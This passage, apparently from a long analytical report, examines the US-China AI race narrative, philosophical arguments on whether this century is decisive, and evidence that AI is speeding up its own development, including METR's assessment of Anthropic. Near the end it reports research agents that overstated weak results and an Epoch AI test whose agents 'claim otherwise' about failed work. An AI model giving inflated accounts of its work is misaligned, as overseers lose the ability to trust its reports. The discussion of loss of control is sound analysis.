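Transformer also describes how American companies have used the story. In 2017 Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, reportedly warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. Scale AI won a $249 million defence contract, and its chief executive later bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the AI war. When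 California considered a bill in 2024 that would have made companies test powerful models before release, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would let China take the lead.

The evidence that companies profit from the story of an AI race with China is stronger than the evidence that the story is false. The heads of several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI, though they spend far less than their American rivals. By August 2026, Axios was reporting that a Chinese model, Kimi K3, had reached frontier-level performance. Chinese companies could be trying hard to catch up even if China has no national AGI project. American talk of a race may also push the Chinese government into one, which is why Ó hÉigeartaigh worries about a self-fulfilling prophecy.

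Belief that AI is a decisive technology only partly explains the talk of a race, since politicians can evidently want to win a race in a normal technology too. Under President Biden, some officials thought that whoever reached AGI first would gain a lasting advantage, and they restricted chip exports partly for that reason. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in the Trump White House, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction that had been "effectively proven wrong", yet the administration kept talking about a race and redefined winning as getting the world to use American technology. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes senators of both parties on the need to beat China, at a hearing where Altman asked for regulation "that does not slow us down".

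People who take superintelligence seriously may even have more reason to oppose a race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, identify three dangers: that a rival wins, that the race causes a war, and that humans lose control of the AI. War could break out because neither side can count AI capabilities the way it counts missiles, so both might expect to win. If humans lose control, it hardly matters which country was ahead. Rendall and colleagues therefore want the United States to work on safety, alone and with others, and to avoid provoking China.

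This argument depends on how likely racing makes a loss of control, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose victory is worth 100 units to a country, a rival's victory 20, and loss of control zero. Without a race, the country has an even chance of finishing first, and there is a 5 percent chance that everyone loses control. The expected value is 0.95 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20), or 57 units. If somebody stays in control, racing raises the country's chance of finishing first to 70 percent and the expected value to 76 units. Racing is then the better choice only if the chance of losing control is below 25 percent, since 0.75 × 76 is also 57. If a rival's victory were also worth zero, that limit would rise only to about 32 percent.

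The benefit of racing may also be smaller than it looks. In Lawfare in May 2026, Arbel and Tokson argue that AI competition has no finish line and that knowledge about AI leaks so quickly that the leader's progress also advances its rivals. If so, the country in the example might take the extra risk and still have only an even chance of finishing first.

### Interests on both sides

When someone stands to gain from a claim, their making it is usually weak evidence for the claim, but it isn't evidence against it. Suppose a reader gives a 20 percent chance to AI being decisive. A chief executive with shares to sell might have a 90 percent chance of calling it decisive if it is, and an 80 percent chance if it isn't. Hearing the executive say so should raise the reader's estimate only to about 22 percent. A scientist with nothing to gain might have a 40 percent chance of saying so if it's true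 and a 10 percent chance if it's false. Hearing the scientist instead should raise the estimate from 20 percent to 50 percent.

Some people who make the claim have little to gain from it. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 and has been warning about superintelligence since. Others have acted against their own interests. Jacob Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic and, according to *The Manufactured End* (Moodie, 2026), told CNN that the executives in charge of AI are gambling with people's lives. One resignation shouldn't count for much, because a large company will probably have a few alarmed employees whether or not the alarm is justified. A larger number should count for more, and Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reports that 1,324 employees of frontier companies signed the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*. But Amodei signed it too, so signing wasn't necessarily a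 protest against one's employer.

People who say AI is safe or ordinary also have interests. Fortune (2026) points out that Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for advanced AI, profits when capable models are widely available, because the people who run them need chips. Governments would be more likely to restrict those chips if they thought of AI as something like a nuclear weapon. But Nvidia also sells to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose spending depends on investors believing that AI will be enormously important. Nvidia therefore benefits most if regulators see AI as an ordinary product while investors still expect it to be revolutionary.

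Investors are in a similar position. Krishnan, who dismissed imminent AGI, used to be a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. That firm and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched a political fund that raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour a "pro-AI agenda", so money from people who build frontier AI supports the reassuring message as well as the alarming one. The investment firm Foundation Capital admits in *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* that "everyone in this fight is self-interested". Konwinski argues for open research and could be right, but he also co-founded Databricks, which may do better if its customers can choose among many models.

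Looking only at people without an obvious stake doesn't settle the matter either, because they disagree. Barry O'Sullivan, a professor of computer science in Cork who seems to have no more of a stake than Hinton, told the Irish Examiner that the threat from AI is overstated and that people should worry far more about climate change.

People's interests predict which remedies they recommend better than they predict whether their forecasts are true. Anthropic and Nvidia both say they want America to stay ahead of China. But Anthropic, which buys advanced chips, wants controls that let fewer of them reach China, while Nvidia, which sells them, calls such controls misguided.

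## Philosophical doubts that this century is decisive

Two arguments apply even if AI becomes as powerful as its makers expect, and neither depends on anyone's motives. MacAskill argued that any particular century is very unlikely to be the most influential one. The philosopher David Thorstad argued that preventing extinction this century may be worth surprisingly little if later centuries are just as dangerous.

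### The odds against any one century

MacAskill measures how influential a time is by the expected good a person could do by spending a fixed amount of resources then, rather than investing it for later. Influence therefore depends partly on what people know. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole human future, but had no way of knowing it, lived at a pivotal time but not an influential one.

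The definition comes from the practical question of whether to spend money on helping now or save it for later. Money that earns 5 percent a year above inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so people who care about the far future have a reason to save unless the present offers unusually good opportunities to help.

Suppose civilisation lasts for 10,000 centuries and exactly one of them is the most influential. Before looking at any evidence, we have no more reason to pick our century than any other, so the chance that it is ours is 1 in 10,000, or odds of 1 to 9,999. Evidence multiplies these odds by how much likelier that evidence is if ours is the most influential century than if it isn't. To reach a probability of 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, the evidence would have to multiply the odds by 9,999/9, or about 1,100.

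MacAskill wrote that a randomised trial that barely reaches statistical significance gives a likelihood ratio of about 3, and that a ratio of 100 counts as decisive evidence. He also counted people instead of centuries, which makes the numbers more extreme. If 100 trillion people are still to come, the chance that you are among the million most influential starts at 1 in 100 million, and raising it to 10 percent takes a ratio of more than 10 million. The arguments that AI will settle the future are informal and concern events that haven't happened yet, so he doubted that they could provide such strong evidence.

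He also finds the claim "fishy", which is different from finding it unlikely. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, but we still accept the result when we see one. If the cards come out in perfect order, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. Similarly, someone who concludes that they live at the most important time ever should suspect their own reasoning. People notice current events more than past ones, and those who want action to prevent extinction have a motive to overstate the danger.

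His example is Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the other Chinese states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The Qin dynasty collapsed about fifteen years after it unified China. But China was a unified empire for much of the next two thousand years, so Li Si may have exaggerated less than the example suggests.

In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), an earlier version of the argument, MacAskill tried to estimate how strong the evidence is. If only one ordinary century in a hundred would give its inhabitants such good reasons to think they were at the hinge of history, those reasons multiply the odds by at most 100, which would raise a prior probability of 1 in 10,000 to about 1 percent. MacAskill's estimate was between 0.1 and 1 percent, though he called the range "very made-up". He added that even a 0.1 percent chance might justify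 spending a good deal on what would matter most if this were the hinge of history.

### Where to start counting

The result of this calculation depends almost entirely on the starting probability. The philosopher Toby Ord, who later wrote *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, argued in the comments on MacAskill's post that early centuries should get a higher starting probability than later ones because some events can happen only once. If humanity goes extinct this century, or somebody locks in a set of values, no one in the next century can face the same choice.

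Ord used a rule associated with the mathematician Laplace. If we know nothing about how likely an event is in each period, and it has not happened in n periods, its chance of happening in the next one is 1/(n + 2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the rule gives about 1 in 2,000 for the coming century. But a modern century contains far more human lives than an ancient one. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so Ord put the chance at about 5 percent, or 2.5 percent on a variant of the rule that he preferred. Evidence only about twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false would be enough to raise 5 percent to about 10 percent.

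MacAskill replied that by this rule the first person should have expected a 50 percent chance of being the strongest person ever, even knowing that billions would follow. The answer also depends on whether we start counting from the first humans, the first farms or the first computers. Ord said he would use the rule only where an early event can prevent later ones, which is true of extinction but not of physical strength. He also thought MacAskill's method supported too strong a conclusion, because it implies that extinction next century is almost impossible before anyone has examined any of the dangers.

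Ord's and MacAskill's estimates differ partly because they are of different things. Ord estimates the chance that a decisive event happens, whereas MacAskill estimates the chance that people alive now can do more about the future than anyone else. A decisive event could happen when nobody knows how to influence it. Still, a reader who can't choose between the methods should end up with a number well above MacAskill's, because giving equal weight to 5 percent and 1 in 10,000 produces about 2.5 percent.

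Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, found a different problem. MacAskill's version of the claim assumes that humanity will have an enormous future. If we knew the claim to be true, we would know that humanity survives, so preventing extinction this century would not be urgent. Parfit meant nearly the opposite. Mogensen suggests assuming only that the *expected* number of future people is enormous.

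This changes the arithmetic. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that this century is the last, and a 90 percent chance that it is the first of 10,000 still to come. The expected number of centuries is about 9,000, so it is tempting to put the chance that ours is the most influential of them at 1 in 9,000. But if this century is the last, it is certain to be the most influential of those remaining. The correct figure is:

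0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/10,000 ≈ 10 percent

In a 2020 correction to his post, MacAskill responded by considering only enormous futures, for which the starting probability is low again. That would be reasonable if the length of the future did not depend on us. But people who let civilisation end this century when they could have saved it would have faced an enormously important choice, even though their future turned out to be short. Mogensen's correction, however, can't show that the danger is real, since the 10 percent in the example comes almost entirely from the assumed 10 percent chance of extinction.

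The distant future may not be relevant to someone deciding whether to act now or save. If nobody can reliably pass on money or advice for more than 1,000 years, the case for acting now only requires this century to be the most influential of about ten, which gives a starting probability of 10 percent. MacAskill agrees this weaker claim is much more plausible, but he sees no strong reason to favour people alive today over those living in the next few centuries.

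### An unusual period

Holden Karnofsky's 2021 series "Most Important Century" argues at length that our time is far from a random draw. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he gives a 15 to 30 percent chance that this century is the most important in some sense. He put the chance that AI able to automate science would arrive by 2100 at about two-thirds. If it did, he saw at least an even chance that humans would soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happened too, he saw at least an even chance that whatever replaced them could build a stable civilisation lasting billions of years. Multiplying these probabilities gives at least 17 percent.

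He says that an argument much like the hinge argument was once his biggest reason for doubt. He begins his answer with what is unusual about the present apart from AI. If people will probably found a stable civilisation across the galaxy within the next 1,000 centuries, the chance that they do so in any given century is about 1 in 1,000. He admits that this is still only about a hundredth of his own estimate.

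Economic growth can probably continue at its present rate for only about another 80 centuries. Karnofsky calculates in *This Can't Go On* that an economy growing by 2 percent a year doubles about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's world economy. Some readers objected that people could keep making life better without using more material. Karnofsky grants that such a future is imaginable, but it would require changes far greater than any in human history.

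If the most influential century must be one of these 80, the starting probability for ours is 1 in 80, and reaching 10 percent takes a ratio of about 9 instead of 1,100. If there is only an even chance that the most influential century is among the 80, the ratio is about 18. MacAskill calls rapid growth the strongest argument on the other side, because people who invent things quickly are more likely to come across the few inventions that settle the future.

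But 80 centuries is a long time. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky reports that a common reaction to his argument is "Call me in a few thousand years". The limits would be close only if growth became much faster. If the economy doubled every year, it would reach them within about 250 years. AI might cause growth like that, but people disagree about whether it will, so the history of growth can't settle the matter.

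The history of AI research gives a weaker reason to expect general AI soon. Karnofsky cites a report that tried to predict its arrival from little more than how long people had worked on it and how much effort they had put in. Research began in earnest only in 1956, and the effort has grown so fast that the coming decades could account for a large share of the total. The report's best guess was a 20 percent chance of general AI by 2100. This makes it look unreasonable to demand extraordinary evidence before even considering that general AI might arrive, though it doesn't show that AI will be decisive.

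MacAskill has since moved some way towards this view. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity he co-founded, titled part of an interview with him "Will was wrong(ish) on AI timelines and hinge of history". His Forethought staff page lists 2026 papers on the character of AI systems and on practical preparations for AGI.

His stated reasons are mostly the speed of progress and the rush of hard-to-reverse decisions that he and Moorhouse describe in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They expect very rapid progress once AI can do much of the work of human researchers, even if AI does not improve its own software and companies stop adding computing power. He also told 80,000 Hours that he had attended seminars for Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013 and found them frustratingly "pie-in-the-sky". The ideas went on to shape the whole debate, and he hopes early work on other neglected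 problems can do the same.

This is a smaller reversal than it looks. MacAskill already thought the most influential people might well live within the next few thousand years. His main reservation was that they might live in a later century than ours. If AI fits several centuries of invention into a few decades, many of those people may be alive now.

A choice about AI could also matter for a very long time without being the most important choice anyone ever makes. MacAskill answers that we should then save our resources for the more important choice. That is good advice only if people survive and remain free to make that choice.

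### What it is worth to survive one century

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, extends a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to show that preventing extinction is often no more valuable when extinction is likely, though most people assume it must be.

Suppose every century of human life is worth v, and in every century humanity has the same chance r of going extinct before it gains that value. Let W be the expected value of the whole future. With probability 1 − r, humanity survives this century, gains v, and then faces a future exactly like the one it faces now:

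W = (1 − r)(v + W)

Solving this gives:

W = v(1 − r)/r

Removing all of this century's risk would guarantee humanity v + W. The gain is (v + W) − W = v, regardless of r.

Removing this century's risk raises the expected value of the future from 4v to 5v if the risk is 20 percent per century, and from 99v to 100v if it is 1 percent. The gain is v either way because a more dangerous world has more risk to remove but a shorter expected future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly.

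A gain of v is large, since v is the value of everything good in the lives of billions of people over a hundred years. But Thorstad disputes the stronger claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more important than anything else. In this model, an action that lowers the risk by a trillionth of its present level is worth a trillionth of v, and lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

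More generous assumptions don't support the stronger claim while risk stays high. Suppose the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. Removing this century's risk then gains v/r, where v is the value of the first century and r is the risk per century. That is 5v when the risk is 20 percent and 500v when it is 0.2 percent. If every century is instead worth v, even halving a 20 percent risk in all of them gains only 5v, raising the value of the future from 4v to 9v.

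The result changes completely if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20 percent this century and 0.1 percent in every later one. Anyone who reaches the next century can then expect a future worth 999v, so surviving this century is worth 1,000v in total. At present humanity has an 80 percent chance of that, worth 800v. Removing this century's risk makes it certain, a gain of 200v. When the danger lasts only one century, the general formula is:

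Gain = v × (risk this century) / (risk in each later century)

The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a dangerous period a "time of perils". The gain from removing this century's risk depends heavily on how long that period lasts. The table shows this gain, in multiples of v, when the risk stays at 20 percent for different numbers of centuries before it falls.

| Later risk per century | 1 century of danger | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
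|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 16 | 8.8 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 160 | 83 | 28 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 1,600 | 820 | 270 | 30 | 1.0 |

If the danger lasts ten centuries, most of the gain disappears because humanity would probably not survive until the safe period. Giving existential risk overwhelming priority therefore requires expecting the danger to fall both soon and by a very large amount.

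In an online exchange, Thorstad agreed that even a one-in-a-million chance of a large enough fall in later risk can make the value astronomical again. For example, a one-in-a-million chance that later risk drops to one in a billion per century adds about 200v, as much as being certain that it drops to 0.1 percent. But the case then depends on a tiny probability of an enormous benefit, and MacAskill himself says that nobody has a good theory of how to value such prospects.

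The model also treats every catastrophe as extinction. A permanent tyranny would leave people alive in a world that might have little or even negative value, so preventing one could matter more than these figures imply.

### Whether AI could end the danger

Sagan hoped that humanity would become wiser, but Thorstad finds this too vague to explain so large a fall in risk. Greater unity between countries would help, for example, because a world government would care about everyone and not only one country's citizens. But India and China each contain more than 15 percent of the world's people, so a world government would care about less than seven times as many people as either of their governments does. Even for a country with 5 percent, the increase would be only twentyfold, far less than the argument requires.

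Thorstad thinks the best argument comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who modelled what happens as societies get richer. An extra purchase matters less to a rich person, and a rich society has more to lose, so it should spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that consumption is the source of danger in Aschenbrenner's model, whereas people who fear AI and engineered viruses blame technology. Safety research can also create dangers, since the knowledge needed to steer an asteroid away from Earth could be used to steer one towards it. Each country also has a reason to let the others pay for safety.

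Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the existential risk from natural causes this century at only 1 in 10,000, and the total existential risk at about 1 in 6. MacAskill points out that a hostile superintelligence could conquer two planets almost as easily as one.

Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI itself will end the time of perils, perhaps by putting civilisation under a single authority that can manage every risk. For people who think AI will be decisive, this is the most important possibility.

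Surviving the arrival of AI would not be enough to make removing this century's risk worth 200v. Almost two-thirds of Ord's one-in-six estimate of that risk comes from misaligned superintelligence. Suppose humanity gets past that danger for good and the other risks continue at a little over 6 percent a century. By the formula above, removing this century's risk then gains only about 2.6v. To reach 200v, AI would also have to cut the remaining risks nearly eightyfold.

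AI might help protect against dangerous technologies. It could detect new pathogens early, repair software before attackers find the flaws, and check whether countries are keeping their treaties. But it would also help people invent weapons, and if it fits a century's worth of inventions into a decade, many more dangerous ones may arrive in that decade too. Past experience is not very encouraging either, since nobody has found a way to make nuclear weapons harmless in the more than eighty years they have existed.

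AI would have to deal with nearly every danger, including the danger it poses itself. If it ended war and disease but had a 1 percent chance each century of failing catastrophically, removing today's 20 percent risk would gain 20v instead of 200v.

An authority strong enough to stop everyone from making a deadly virus could probably also prevent its own replacement, which would be a form of lock-in. Life under it might be safer but much worse. If that life were worth only a tenth as much per century as life now, the gain would again fall from 200v to about 20v.

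The hope that AI will end the danger is largely the lock-in argument applied to a good outcome, and it needs the same kind of evidence that AI can stay reliable for a very long time. It still deserves some weight. If there is a 10 percent chance that AI brings later risk down to 0.1 percent per century and a 90 percent chance that risk stays at 20 percent, removing this century's risk is worth about 21v. That is far from astronomical, but it is about twenty times what removing the risk would be worth if later risk were certain to stay at 20 percent.

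### Cluelessness

Even if a choice about AI will affect the next million years, we may not know which option is better. Suppose a policy will make the future either better or worse by 200v. If we are 51 percent confident that it helps, its expected value is (0.51 − 0.49) × 200v, or 4v. If the right figure is 49 percent, its expected value is −4v, and hardly anyone can judge AI policy to within two percentage points.

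Philosophers call this inability to tell whether an action's long-run effects are good or bad overall "cluelessness". Some cases are harmless. For example, holding a door open for a stranger may change whom the stranger meets and therefore who is born, but we have no reason to expect those people to be better or worse than those who would otherwise have been born.

AI policy is harder because there are often good reasons on both sides. Restricting a rival's chips may allow more time for safety work, but may also convince the rival that it is in a race. Warnings about superintelligence may persuade some people to work on safety and others to build it first. MacAskill attended Bostrom's seminars and didn't foresee that they would matter, and judging whether their influence has been good is harder still.

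MacAskill's second argument against the claim that we live at the hinge of history is about this kind of ignorance. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and regarded slavery as natural. Such a person, given money to spend on the distant future, would have had little idea how to help and might have done harm. We would rather they had saved the money for us, and people in 2400 may wish we had saved ours for them. His list of what we still don't know includes how AI will develop, whether civilisation could recover from a collapse, and how to forecast more than a few years ahead.

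Mogensen doubts this argument partly because the line between spending and investing is unclear. MacAskill counts recruiting more altruists as investment but seems to count changing a society's values as spending. Training people to work on AI safety could count as either. The argument also assumes that we are more influential than everyone before us, which should itself seem unlikely if we are a random draw from history.

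Waiting for better knowledge makes sense only if the choice will still be open. In one of MacAskill's examples, we have a 60 percent chance of choosing correctly now, and someone later would have an 80 percent chance. Waiting is then better only if the chance that the choice stays open is above 75 percent, because 0.8 × 0.75 is 0.6. With these odds, anyone who thinks AI has more than a one-in-four chance of closing off the choice first has reason to act now, even with worse judgement.

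Cluelessness is less of a problem for preventing extinction than for most long-term aims. Extinction is permanent, so someone trying to prevent it doesn't need to predict politics centuries from now. They need to believe that a future with people is better than one without, and to know that their policy lowers the risk, which the asteroid example shows is not always obvious. Choosing which company or country should lead in AI requires much more foresight, because the result depends on how the leader and its successors behave for generations.

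John Adams, later the second American president, thought his country's new institutions would last for "thousands of years" and so had to begin right. The constitution has lasted more than two centuries, but its drafters didn't plan for political parties, and their method of electing a president and vice-president worked so badly that the country had to amend it within seventeen years. They had at least included a way to make amendments. Early rules for AI may need one even more, although making rules easy for wise successors to correct also makes them easy for a would-be dictator to remove.

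## Evidence on whether AI speeds up its own development and stays under human control

People can amend early rules for AI only if they have time to notice what is going wrong and still control AI. Those who expect AI to be decisive think it may soon speed up its own development so much that people won't have time to amend the rules, and that people may lose control of it. Those who regard AI as a normal technology doubt both. There is now some evidence on each point, though most of it comes from inside AI companies or from a few small experiments.

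### When the loop runs away

Companies already use AI to help build better AI, which is the feedback loop behind Good's intelligence explosion. But the loop won't necessarily keep speeding up progress, because the easiest discoveries usually come first, leaving harder ones for later.

Suppose a company's AIs do all its research on a fixed number of chips. Its software efficiency is the amount of useful AI work it gets from each chip, so doubling efficiency lets the same chips do the work of twice as many AI researchers. The number of times efficiency doubles when the company's cumulative research doubles is called r. If r is greater than 1, AI research improves efficiency enough that each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last.

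Suppose r is 0.8. To double its efficiency again, the company has to multiply its total research by 2^(1/0.8), or about 2.4. But its workforce has only doubled, so this takes about 1.2 times as long as the previous doubling. If r is 1.25, it has to multiply the total by only about 1.74, and the next doubling takes about 0.87 times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

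| r | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.8 years | 24.6 years |
| 0.9 | 2 years | 14.5 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.1 | 6.8 months | 7.7 years |
| 1.25 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |

Ten doublings multiply efficiency about a thousandfold. Even when r is 0.8, the company achieves that gain in 25 years, so a loop that slows down can still change a great deal. When r is 1.25, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within eight years, which is impossible. Physical limits would stop the growth at some level, possibly one far above today's AI.

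The value of r also affects how much a lead matters. Suppose a rival follows the same path six months behind. After half a year, the leader's software is about 1.4 times as efficient as the rival's. Once the leader's efficiency has doubled ten times, its software is about 3.2 times as efficient as the rival's if r is 1.25, but only 7 percent more efficient if r is 0.8. Amodei's worry that nobody could catch the leader is therefore much more plausible if r is above 1, provided the rival can't copy or steal the leader's methods.

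Scarce computing power could stop the loop even then, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, doubling the number of AI researchers without adding chips makes research only 1.41 times as fast. With r at 1.25, the next doubling still requires 1.74 times as much total research, so it takes 1.23 times as long as the last. Under this assumption, r would have to be above 2 for each doubling to take less time than the last. This constraint would be weaker if better software also made each experiment need less computing power.

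Slow experiments could have a similar effect. If testing an idea takes a three-month training run, and each idea builds on the last, a company can test only four ideas in sequence each year, however fast its AIs think. Testing many ideas at once helps less when they depend on one another.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of r. Ho and Whitfill, of the research group Epoch AI, think the debate about a software-driven explosion depends on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve them.

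### The acceleration at Anthropic

The most detailed public evidence comes from a study of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

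Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's analysis of Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR estimated that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

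METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, progress without AI's help would now be about 1.2 times the old rate.

A new training method discovered by humans can also double the pace of progress, so a doubling isn't by itself evidence of a feedback loop. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index had already begun to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly coinciding with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Progress was already fast by historical standards during the period METR used as its baseline, which makes a further doubling more impressive.

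The public can't check the attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR took no payment and disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, but it acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion.

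The result surprised some people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the loop described above.) The unreleased models make it much harder to believe that there was a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, though Mowshowitz says someone who looked only at public models could still argue for that.

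Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for how much AI speeds up AI development. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures in the private version of Anthropic's assessment to calculate a speedup of 1.97 times from one leading indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

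In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Investors can sue a company for misleading them in such a filing, so this is better evidence than a blog post would be. But it is partly a forecast by a company that wants people to buy its shares.

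### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Progress in AI comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If only algorithmic progress speeds up, it has to speed up by more than total progress does. For the total rate of progress to double, the rate of algorithmic progress has to triple if algorithms used to account for half of all progress, but rise only about 2.1-fold if they accounted for nine tenths.

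Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has given reasons to prefer the second figure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, he wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders had usually guessed too high. This supports the case for a software-driven explosion, since it suggests that a company could make rapid progress without much larger training runs. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If good algorithms come from large numbers of experiments, chips could still be the bottleneck.

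Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She assumes that algorithms are now improving two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the supply of chips for experiments grows no faster than before, the pace of progress rises with the square root of research labour, so that labour must have become four to nine times as productive. Allowing for easy discoveries running out sooner raises her estimate to roughly ten times. She compares this to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

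That match is less reassuring than it looks. When Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey for its February risk report, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, framing and other problems. People also find it hard to judge how long a task would have taken without AI. Cotra herself says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

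### Agents as researchers

AI does much worse when it has to do research on its own. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two good unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in AI model credits, further credits for experiments, and full access to a computer and the web. The original papers' human authors graded the agents' papers as submissions to a top conference. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but both of their papers were rejected, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

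The agents began reasonably well, with hypotheses close to those of the human researchers. But they tested these hypotheses on small datasets, some of which they had made up, and then presented weak negative results as important findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They sent drafts to AI reviewers, who pointed out many of the problems that the human authors later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats. Neither agent had spent half of its $3,000 budget by the end.

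Two papers is a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. Kapoor and Narayanan, who argue that AI is a normal technology, helped to lead the study. However, a second run on one of the questions, using a different company's model and software, failed in nearly all the same ways. The team also released the reviews so that others could check them.

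*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an Epoch AI experiment on a narrower problem with a measurable result. AI agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments costing thousands of dollars, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15 percent of the human method's improvement and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 only 2 percent. The paper's subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", refers to the agents' reports, which made the results sound better than they were.

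Those models weren't the newest, even in October 2026. Epoch AI also tested two newer ones, which did better but didn't fully solve the problem. Both already had information about the human method. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a test of six models, including the two in its title, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

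### Why both results can be right

An AI can make researchers much faster without being able to replace any of them. If a researcher spends 80 percent of the week on engineering and 20 percent choosing questions and judging answers, an AI that makes only the engineering ten times as fast makes the researcher about 3.6 times as productive. The same AI could not replace the researcher, because if it worked alone for six days, it would choose a bad question and write a bad paper about it.

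Consistent with this, METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life". The assessment also concerned well-specified tasks. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was mainly in programming and mathematics, where companies can train models by trial and error because a computer can easily check the answers, which it cannot do for open-ended research questions.

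Some tension remains, though, because even infinitely fast engineering would make the researcher in the example only five times as productive. For the tenfold gain that Cotra estimates, judgement would have to take less than a tenth of the original time, or AI would have to speed up judgement too, perhaps by summarising results or trying so many ideas that researchers needed less insight. If neither is true, the estimate is too high, or human discoveries explain more of the acceleration than METR thinks.

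Measuring how much work AI does doesn't settle whether it speeds up its own development. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) says that OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its agents were doing 3.1 days of work for each day of human work. If half of that work was on experiments that nobody would have bothered to run before, the agents could be adding much less to progress than to the amount of work done.

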